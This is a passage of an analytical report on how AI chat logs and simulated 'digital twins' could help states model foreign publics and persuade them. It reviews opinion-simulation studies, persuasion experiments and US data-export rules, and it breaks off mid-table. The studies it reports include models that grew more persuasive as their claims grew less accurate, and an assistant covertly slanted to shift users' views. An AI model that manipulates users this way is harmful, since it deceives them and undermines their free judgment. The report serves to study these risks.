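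The twins were also stereotyped. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a synthetic respondent with the same demographics than to the real person's. The twins were too well informed and too rational. They were most accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate, so an analyst who relied on them would understand a foreign country's elite better than the voters who resent that elite.

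These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', and the newer model is probably only part of the reason. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version they tested had an average correlation above 0.23. The questions seem to matter more. The General Social Survey covers settled views on religion, family and politics, and the twins had been given the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. In most of the 19 studies, people reacted to something new. When Park and colleagues had participants play economic games for real money, even their best twins predicted the choices no better than assuming everyone plays like the average person.

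So twins seem fairly good at filling in a person's settled opinions but poor at predicting how that person will react to something unfamiliar, which is mostly what a propagandist needs to know.

Park and colleagues found a result that a propagandist might like when they repeated five published experiments on the twins. The best twins typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold, but they ranked the five experiments by size of effect almost correctly. If slogans worked the same way, a campaigner could learn which slogan was strongest but not whether it was worth using. Five experiments are too few to rely on, though, and a model may be reproducing published results from its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when their twins showed a well-known bias towards default options in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it.

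Anyone using digital twins needs some real answers to check them against. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) recommends collecting these from the target population whenever possible, even if a correction has already worked elsewhere. A foreign government following this advice would still have to poll the population it wants to simulate.

### Simulating American attitudes to China

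The published study closest to the feared use is from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce how American opinion of China changed between 2005 and 2025.

The researchers started with two public data sets, the 2024 General Social Survey and 3,849 profiles from X. They paired survey respondents with X users from the same region who were similar in gender, race and party, then used a DeepSeek model to work out each pair's interests. This produced about 2,000 simulated Americans, or agents, each with 50 features. Each agent combines one person's survey answers with another person's posts, so none is a digital twin.

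The researchers also collected more than 100,000 news articles about China. In each simulated year, an agent saw 50 headlines, chose five articles to read and revised its opinion of China on subjects such as politics, the economy and technology. At the end of the year it rated China on the four-point scale used in yearly polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers compared the agents' ratings with Pew's results.

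The agents became far more negative about China than real Americans did. With GPT-4o, the average error was 28.9%. The researchers tried several corrections, including rewriting the articles in neutral language. Adding a "devil's advocate" worked better. This second AI agent pointed out weak arguments and missing context in the articles before the first agent formed its opinion, which halved GPT-4o's error to 14.3%. With Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, the error was still 24.9% after the devil's advocate was added.

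Sukiennik and colleagues think the devil's advocate helped because real people check the news against what they already know. That may be true, but the set-up also pushed the agents towards strong opinions. Every agent had to read about China every year, which many Americans never do, and had to change its opinion of any affected subject. The news was also an unusual mix for Americans, since 41% of the articles came from The Guardian, a British newspaper.

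Each run used only 50 of the 2,000 agents. A poll of 50 real people would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

The simulation matched the direction of public opinion better than its level. The views of China held by GPT-4o's agents worsened at roughly the same pace as the public's, and the agents often put groups such as Democrats and Republicans in the right order. But both models reproduced more of the declines in American opinion than the recoveries.

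The results also depended on the model. In one experiment, the researchers swapped China and the United States in the articles, so that the agents read the same news about America. GPT-4o's agents became less negative, while Qwen's became much more negative. The researchers suspect that each model is biased towards the country where it was developed. An intelligence agency that used a domestic model to simulate a rival's public could therefore mistake its own country's prejudices for foreign opinion.

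The academic team used only public data, needed no chat logs and published its code. It wrote that it wanted to understand attitudes rather than influence them. The team needed Pew's polls to find out that the agents were too negative and that the devil's advocate helped. Someone simulating a public that nobody polls could not check for that bias or tell whether a devil's advocate reduced it.

### Military interest in China and the United States

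Chinese military researchers have also simulated online opinion, though that of their own public. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), who wrote *POSIM*, work at the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou and received money from a national defence science fund. Weiss and Green (2025), in *The PLA Goes Back to School*, describe the university as a military school that mainly trains officers for the Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber attack and defence.

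POSIM recreates three controversies from 2025 on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They concerned a public figure's expensive earrings, a harassment case at Wuhan University and a restaurant chain accused of serving pre-prepared food. For each controversy, a language model used the earlier posts of 1,500 to 2,000 real users to write a profile of each user, including a psychological type such as "anti-authority resentment". The simulation advances in ten-minute steps. At each step, it activates some of the simulated users and shows them a feed. Each of them then updates its beliefs and emotions, settles on a motive and decides whether to like, repost or comment. The simulation activates more users after a news event or a burst of posts.

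The correlation between simulated and real activity over time was between 0.73 and 0.81. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the program the timing of each real news event, which someone forecasting a controversy wouldn't have.

An operator can save the simulation at any moment and rerun it from that point with a different response, which would be as useful to a propagandist as to a press officer. In the restaurant case, the company's actual response left 79% of emotions negative. Talking to customers reduced this to 74%, and silence raised it to 83%. In the earrings case, the researchers edited the agents' beliefs directly. Making all the agents more rational reduced negative emotion from 84% to 57%, but making them all more empathetic raised it to 88%. Zhang and colleagues call this an "empathy paradox", but they found it in their program and didn't test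 it on people, whose beliefs no government can edit directly.

The POSIM paper presents the system as a tool for "governance" and states that it has been validated only on Weibo. Applying it to Americans would require similarly complete records of who replied to whom. GoLaxy, for example, had few posts from Facebook.

The American counterpart is more openly about foreigners. *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment*, a 2026 conference abstract by Volkova, describes a system for military planners. It builds digital twins with psychological profiles and cultural backgrounds, writes messages to suit a planner's goals and audience, and tests them on the simulated population. The planner can then measure changes in opinion and emotion and revise the strategy. Volkova is training agents on public data from the Philippines, China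 and Taiwan to support the American military command for the Indo-Pacific.

Volkova's stated aims are deterrence and countering hostile narratives, but a system that tests messages on a simulated Taiwanese public could be used for attack as easily as for defence. It is unclear how well the system works. She tested one component on posts about Russia and Ukraine and found that it made the agents' writing more like that of real online communities, but an agent can sound like a Filipino voter and still be wrong about what would change that voter's mind. The abstract gives no figures for how accurately the system predicts reactions.

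### Why millions of users can be worse than a small poll

An AI assistant's operator might hope to avoid these problems by counting what its real users say. But its users are not a random sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error when someone uses a sample's average as an estimate for the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

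Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and holding the opinion. In a random sample ρ is close to zero, because holding the opinion doesn't affect anyone's chance of selection.

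Suppose 10% of adults use the assistant, so f is 0.1 and the square root is 3. If σ is 0.5 and ρ is only 0.02, the error is 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or three percentage points, so 53% of users hold the opinion, compared with 50% of all adults.

The size of the random poll that would do equally well is f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which here is 0.111/0.0004, or about 280 people. This depends on the users' share of the population, not their number. In a country with 50 million adults, the operator would have the views of five million people but know the national figure no better than a pollster who had reached 280 at random. It would also be much too confident, because the usual margin of error for five million answers is about 0.04 points, while the true error is three points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

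By the same calculation, the estimate from the French logs, which overstated opposition to a pension reform by 5.2 points, is as accurate as a random poll of about 90 people.

Real data can be worse. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. At that level, answers from 2.3 million voters would give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) examined a 2021 survey that recruited Indians through Facebook and overestimated the Covid vaccination rate by an average of 37 percentage points. Its roughly 25,000 answers a week were about as accurate as two random ones. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week did better but was still off by an average of 14 points.

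Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded answers are true. Inferring opinions from chats adds another source of error, which the Indian survey avoided by asking people whether they had been vaccinated.

### What weighting can repair

Pollsters correct a skewed sample by counting people from under-represented groups more heavily, which is called weighting. Suppose 70% of an assistant's users are graduates, compared with 30% of the population. Among users, 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a trade deal. Unweighted support is 54%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 46%.

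Weighting corrects the imbalance in education, but it assumes that non-graduates who use the assistant have the same views as those who don't. If only 35% of all non-graduates support the deal, and the figure for graduates is right, true support is 42.5%. In that case, weighting has removed about two-thirds of the error, and the rest can't be detected from the logs.

The analyst also needs to know which group each user belongs to. The Indian figures already included weights for age and gender, but Facebook had calculated them from profile details that often differed from people's survey answers. Men were 84% of respondents before weighting and 66% afterwards, compared with 52% of Indian adults. The weights did not account for education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of adults. An analyst who had to guess gender from chats, as in the Rutgers study of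 ChatGPT histories, would have a similar problem.

Weights are most effective when they are based on the outcome the analyst wants to estimate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) discusses a large American survey that weights its 2024 voters to match that year's election result, which is possible only after the election. A foreign analyst could use the previous election's result instead if the logs showed how users had voted, but would have to assume that the same kinds of people were missing from the data in both elections.

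Weighting can also give false reassurance. Statisticians often report an "effective sample size" for weighted data, but the usual version accounts only for the precision lost through unequal weights, not for the selection bias that remains (*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, 2026).

### Trends and small groups

A sample that misstates the level of opinion may still measure changes in it correctly, as long as the bias stays the same. If 53% of users support a war when 50% of the country does, and later 43% of users support it when 40% of the country does, the operator sees the full ten-point drop.

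Yang and colleagues found some support for this. Large Facebook surveys were equivalent to a larger random sample when the researchers used them to measure changes over time, or differences between men and women, than when they used them to estimate the overall vaccination rate. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of the American version of the survey, similarly argues that such data can estimate the national level poorly and still be useful for following trends. It puts the survey's effective sample at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for questions about where to send resources.

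The way an assistant's users differ from the general population may be less stable than it is for Facebook's users. If a phone maker installs the assistant on cheap handsets, more poor people will use it, and the opinions in the logs will shift even if nobody has changed their mind. An operator can reduce this problem by following the same users over time. It also has to separate opinion from curiosity, since a surge of questions about conscription may follow a television drama rather than a change in public opinion.

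Having many users helps most with studying small groups. In a country of 50 million adults, a random poll of 1,000 would include, on average, one person from a town of 50,000 adults. If a tenth of those adults used an AI assistant, it would have 5,000 users there. They would be a skewed sample, but one poll respondent provides almost no information about the town. The same advantage applies to reservists, dockworkers or an ethnic minority, provided that the operator can recognise them.

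The sensible approach would be to combine an ordinary poll with the logs, using the poll to set the national level of opinion and the logs to track where and when opinion is moving. Meng advises giving a small, high-quality sample far more weight than its size alone would justify. An operator that combined the sources this way could have a useful population model without solving the sampling problem.

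### What would private chats add?

None of these simulations used chat logs, so they don't measure how much such logs would improve on public surveys. The closest substitute is Park and colleagues' interviews, which raised accuracy from 69.3% to 72.8% when added to a person's survey answers. That gain is worthwhile, but the model was nearly as accurate with good survey data alone.

An ordinary chat history would probably add less to a model of political opinion than an interview transcript, because ordinary chats seldom touch on politics. The interviewer asked about people's upbringing, work, family and views on society. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

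Chat histories are longer than a two-hour interview, but length seems to matter little. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The short notes that assistants already save about their users might therefore be nearly as useful for this purpose as the full logs, if they covered the right subjects.

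An operator could have its assistant interview users, as Anthropic has done. It could also survey a few thousand users, train a model to predict their answers from their chats, and apply it to everyone else, much as Kogan did with Facebook Likes. Park and colleagues tested a version of this design that used interviews and surveys instead of chats. They trained an open-weight model on some participants' answers and had it predict other people's answers to the same questions. It scored 75.2%, the best result in the study, compared with 62.2% when the same training used demographics instead of the interviews and surveys.

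Researchers could measure what chats add by building one set of twins from survey answers alone and another from the same answers plus chat histories, then testing both on questions they had held back. The Rutgers team had most of what this required but would have needed a longer questionnaire. OpenAI or DeepSeek could run the test on a much larger scale and would not have to publish the result.

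How much people's chats with AI would add to existing polls probably depends on the country. Americans have already been surveyed extensively, and anyone can download the General Social Survey. In Belarus or Cuba, where reliable independent polls are scarce, even a skewed set of chats from the few people who use AI could be among the best evidence of public opinion available.

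## Whether knowing the audience makes AI more persuasive

Knowing an audience can help a propagandist tailor a message to one person, learn which arguments work on which groups, or choose whom to address. Researchers have tested tailoring repeatedly, usually by having a chatbot argue with people about politics, and it seems to add little to a message's persuasiveness. There is less evidence on the other two uses, though they may help a propagandist more.

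### Facts add more than tailoring

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Averaged across set-ups, the models moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side they argued for, compared with a control group. When the team surveyed some of the participants who had chatted with GPT-4o again a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

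Some of the models had information about the person. The simplest version used the person's first rating and their written reason for it. More detailed versions added nine facts, such as age, gender and party, and used them in training. Across all versions, tailoring added an average of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the typical effect, and no version added more than one point.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
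| --- | --- |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, because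 a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

This instruction does not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave it to models arguing about American policy. It slightly helped three of them but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. The models were still more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On immigration, they raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had found no such advantage over advertisements for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

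AI's advantage over human persuaders also seems to come from how much it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive by 4.6 points. AI wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

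### Why GPT-4 did well with personal details

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. The study did not measure whether the change lasted.

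That figure compares a tailored AI with an ordinary person, so it does not isolate the effect of tailoring. The paper also compared GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them, and originally reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. The details raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the margin of error runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise.

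The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues' range includes a gain as small as the one in the British experiments, which had far more participants and could measure it precisely. Tailoring may also have been more useful in the debates, because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage and couldn't present many facts, which made it more important to choose the right one.

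That explanation may be incomplete, because the evidence that tailoring helps with short written messages is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages using up to nine personal attributes. On average, these did no better than a good generic message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also reports no clear advantage. However, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their politics, and were willing to give slightly more money to a politician who used matching messages. These results may reflect how much people liked the messages rather than whether the messages changed their minds.

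Most of these models had little more information about a person than a survey company would. An assistant that remembers months of conversations has much more, and none of these experiments measured how much that adds to political persuasion. *Tailored to you* (2026) came closest to those conditions, but it did not test persuasion. It had 992 people ask language models for advice over five days, and those whose model was personalised differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information.

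### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the conversations moved people's preference by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

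The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025. Canadians whose chatbot argued for Mark Carney were 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot argued for Pierre Poilievre. These were stated intentions, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In Poland the researchers also tested a chatbot that did not personalise its arguments. Removing personalisation made no significant difference to whom people said they would vote for in the first round, but it may have affected turnout. The personalised chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters by 4.4 points, and without personalisation the effect disappeared. This result could be due to chance, because even the personalised chatbot had no such effect on his opponent's supporters. Removing facts from the chatbot's arguments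 had a clearer effect in Canada, where it cut the gain in votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5.

### Learning which arguments work

An operator with millions of conversations could study which replies change people's minds. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, using 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

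The researchers also gave the program personal details so that it could learn which replies suited which people. Like the other kinds of tailoring, this added less than a point to the persuasive effect. Millions of conversations might reveal finer differences between groups, but no public experiment has been that large.

An operator's logs also lack the ratings that the researchers' program learned from, which people gave of their own views before and after each chat. Ordinary users don't rate their views on a trade deal before asking about it, so the operator would have to survey some users or guess their views from what they typed later.

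An AI may not need much detail about each group to be more persuasive. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested many political messages on Americans to see which worked best on whom. Almost any message moved opinion on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. On immigration, messages clearly moved opinion only when they were matched to the person. Matching on more than one trait didn't make the messages more persuasive, so a foreign state might get most of the benefit from an ordinary poll that recorded people's party.

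### Choosing whom to address

Information about an audience could be more useful for choosing whom to address than for deciding how to address them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI urge British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it produced extra signatures mainly among those who did. A campaign to bring out protesters would therefore do better to target sympathisers, and a campaign to change votes would do better to target people who are not yet supporters.

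Even a rough model could help a great deal in choosing whom to talk to. Suppose 30% of a country sympathises with a cause, and conversations produce 30 extra signatures per 100 sympathisers but only 5 per 100 other people. Talking to 100,000 people at random would yield 9,000 extra signatures from the 30,000 sympathisers and 3,500 from everyone else, or 12,500 in total. If the organisers used a rough model and only 60% of the people it picked were sympathisers, they would get 20,000. That is a 60% gain, compared with the 5% or so that tailoring added in the British experiments.

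These numbers are invented, and nobody has publicly tested whether chat logs can pick an audience this well. The traits that matter most may also be hard to find in logs. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 14 characteristics of the people the AI was trying to persuade. Only people's existing opinion and their knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of AI's lead over humans. People seldom discuss politics with assistants, so a poll or a list of party members might identify sympathisers better than chat logs.

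### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

An operator could also slant its assistant's answers without telling users. This can work when people are already discussing the subject. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which models with a partisan slant shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget. People shifted even when the slant went against their own party's position, and noticing it did little to protect them.

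Most users don't ask their assistant about politics, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday use. They built a chatbot that could search the web and handle files, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Many users gave it a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, some people's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their existing view on a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, after which some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

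Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers chose basic income because it fits naturally into chats about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. When too few people were seeing the arguments, they added economic news and suggested topics. Even so, 40% of the people using the slanted chatbot never encountered basic income. Other subjects would have been harder, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

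The slanted chatbot's arguments were also weak when they reached people. The estimated shift among those people was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Limited reach roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of passing remarks reduced it by a further factor of about five. The slanted chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

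An earlier test on the same platform produced a result between these two. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. A slanted assistant is therefore most likely to persuade users when they raise the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

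People noticed even the mild slant on basic income. They were somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A state that controlled an assistant might not mind losing revenue, but every user who left would also stop supplying data.

A determined operator might shift views more than this experiment did, because the researchers did not train the chatbot to persuade and changed only its instructions, which they kept restrained. Even a one-point shift could matter in a very close race. If a tenth of Michigan's 4.8 million voters in 2016 had used a slanted assistant and one in a hundred of those users had switched from Trump to Clinton, the 4,800 switched votes would have cut Trump's 10,704-vote lead by 9,600. But views on a presidential candidate are probably much harder to move than views on basic income.

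### Persuasion outside paid experiments

The large effects all come from studies of paid participants. Outside a study, most voters would never begin a nine-minute argument about housing policy, and those who did could end the conversation at any time. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side's campaign, whereas most of these experiments present only one side. The effects of two rival chatbots might largely cancel out.

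The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A foreign state would therefore have to reach voters shortly before an election or keep reaching them, and repeated contact gives platforms and journalists more chances to notice the campaign.

### Groups of AI personas

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argued in *Science* in January 2026 that coordination is the greater danger. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describes groups of AI-run accounts with lasting identities and memories. Such a group could join online communities, adjust to how people respond, and make a fringe view look like common opinion. No single account has to win an argument, because people take cues from what others around them seem to believe. The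 accounts could also test many versions of a message and keep those that spread, learning about their audience as they went.

If this is right, experiments with one chatbot and one person do not test the main risk. People could be influenced without choosing to talk to an AI, and a false impression of what their neighbours think might sway those who would ignore a political argument. Operators would need to know their audience from the start to decide which communities to join and how to sound like a believable member.

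The article warns about what such systems could do but does not measure whether they change opinions. The accounts still have to escape detection and get real people to read them, which the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed mostly failed to do.

One way to avoid detection is to use real people's accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues) describes campaign apps that use AI to write posts in each supporter's own style, which supporters then publish under their own names. One such product, LogiVote, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Its sales show that there is a market for the method, but they don't show that it changes votes. A foreign state would need thousands of local volunteers to install its app, and any of them could tell a journalist about it.

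## American and Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad

A foreign state can often buy the data it wants on an audience. In 2024 the magazine WIRED bought location data on phones in Germany from an American data broker. It found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, an air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. The Department of Justice (2025) cited this investigation in the final rule for its Data Security Program, which limits the flow of Americans' personal data to China and five other countries.

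Congress had already passed a narrower law in April 2024, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA). Both target companies that pass Americans' data to foreigners. Neither would stop an American broker from selling a Chinese buyer location data on ordinary Germans in Germany, or an American from typing her own private information into a Chinese app.

### What the Data Security Program covers

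President Joe Biden ordered the program in February 2024, and the Trump administration let it take effect on 8 April 2025. It covers dealings with six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also covers dealings with people who live in those countries, companies based in them, foreign companies at least half owned by interests in them, and the foreign employees of any of these companies. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio counts as an American under the program unless the department names him individually.

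The rule protects six kinds of data, and for each kind it applies only above a certain volume.

| Kind of data | Volume at which the rule applies |
| --- | --- |
| Genetic and related molecular data | 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for the rest |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
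| Financial data, including purchase histories | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name and email address with an IP address | 100,000 people |

These volumes are totals over 12 months between one American company and one foreign recipient. If a data set contains several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. There is no minimum for location data from certain government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

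The rule still applies if a company encrypts the data or removes names. The department argued that combining anonymous records with other records can often identify people, and researchers have found the same with chat histories.

### Banned and restricted dealings

The rule covers four kinds of transaction: data brokerage and agreements with vendors, employees and investors. It bans data brokerage, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. It restricts the other three. For example, if an American company hires a Chinese programmer or cloud provider that could access the data, the company must follow security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which are meant to keep the foreign party from seeing the data in a usable form. The rule bans all four kinds of transaction when they involve genetic data.

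The Data Security Program defines "brokerage" unusually broadly. According to FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, recent American laws usually define a data broker as a business that sells data it did not collect directly from consumers, or data on people with whom it has no direct relationship. The program also covers a company that sells its own customers' data. Knowingly including a Chinese social network's tracking code in an American app can be illegal brokerage if the code sends the network enough data on the app's users.

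In one of the rule's examples of the ban, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The chatbot is "capable of reproducing or otherwise disclosing" the data when it answers questions. If the subsidiary knew or should have known this, it has broken the rule, even though it never sent anyone a file. The example concerns data that leaks out of a model, whereas a foreign assistant's logs consist of what users put in.

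An American company that sells data to a foreign buyer, such as a French firm, must have the buyer promise not to resell it to a country of concern. If the company learns that the buyer has broken this promise, it must report the breach within 14 days. The Department of Justice's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), gives the maximum civil penalty as $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

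### Why most chats fall outside

The six kinds of data do not include political opinions or the text of chats as such, but chats can contain data of those kinds. Health data includes symptoms and test results, no matter who holds them, so an American company that sold a Chinese buyer chats in which 10,000 Americans described their illnesses would probably break the ban. Selling only the conversations about politics would probably not break it if the company first removed everything about health, money, location and identity.

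The department also says that inferences alone are not protected data. The rule therefore seems not to cover a file of predictions about how different groups of Americans will react to a tariff if the file contains no identifiers, even though it is a finished population model.

Lists of named people are harder to classify. In one of the rule's examples, a list of addresses counts as linked identifiers because the seller describes them as belonging to members of a country of concern's opposition party in New York. In another, addresses described as households that watched most of a popular television show do not count. It is unclear which example a list of Americans worried about their pensions would resemble.

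Whether the rule covers a foreign AI assistant depends more on the definition of brokerage than on the kinds of data involved. Brokerage requires that the recipient "did not collect or process the data directly from the individuals." When an American describes her illness in detail to DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek collects the data directly from her, so this is not brokerage. Even if she and DeepSeek have a vendor agreement, one person's data falls far short of the thresholds. Ten million Americans could do the same without triggering the rule, because it counts each user's dealings with the company separately.

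The first draft already included the direct-collection wording, and the digital rights group CDT (2024) supported it as a suitable definition of data brokerage. There is a good argument for this limit, since without it the government might have to police what Americans tell foreign websites.

But it fits poorly with the department's reasons for refusing another exemption. Some companies had asked the department to exempt data that people agree to share. It replied that such choices had together helped create the danger, and that the public doesn't have enough information to judge national security. The same reasoning applies to the choice to install a Chinese app.

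The rule can also treat a Chinese company more strictly if it opens an American subsidiary. If DeepSeek set up a company in California to run its American service, that company would count as American, and licensing its users' health data in bulk to the parent in Hangzhou would be illegal brokerage. The ban does not apply if DeepSeek serves the same users directly from Hangzhou.

### Personal communications and expressive material

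Two further exemptions come from the 1977 law on emergency economic powers that authorizes the program. That law does not let the president regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials" such as films, books and news reports.

It is unclear whether the exemption for personal communications covers messages to a chatbot. Their content is often personal, but there is no person at the other end, and the government could argue that the data itself is valuable. The exemption for informational materials covers only expressive works that were complete at the time of the transaction. A finished essay uploaded for correction might qualify, but an answer the assistant writes might not. These questions would matter if the government extended the rule to direct collection.

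The department said it would consider whether to widen the rule to cover data scraping and the access that companies linked to hostile states gain by providing services. The rule currently excludes data that is already lawfully public, so it does not stop a firm like GoLaxy from copying posts from X.

### Can thresholds prevent population modelling?

The Justice Department considered population models in its rule, which cites a 2020 assessment by the National Intelligence Council that personal data and AI would let China automatically pick out foreign "individuals and groups" to target with propaganda or censorship. The department also pointed out that data on a few people can be used to draw conclusions about many more. Its example was Meta's advertising system, which can take a list with as few as 100 people from one country and find a much larger audience that resembles them.

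The thresholds limit how many people a foreign state can profile, but they do little to limit what it can learn about the country as a whole. A broker can sell a Chinese buyer health data on 9,999 Americans without reaching the limit. If those people were a random sample, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, smaller than in most opinion polls. A broker's list is rarely random, but a larger list from the same source would have the same bias.

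### The 2024 data-broker act

PADFAA has no volume threshold, so selling one person's record can be illegal. It also covers more kinds of data, including photos, information about minors, and private communications such as emails and direct messages. Conversations with an assistant might count as private communications, though the act does not mention them.

The act applies to fewer companies because it covers only data brokers in the usual sense, meaning businesses that sell data they did not collect from the people it describes. OpenAI, for example, would not be a data broker if it sold its own users' chats. The act also exempts data that a broker sends at the request of the person it describes.

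| | Data Security Program | PADFAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
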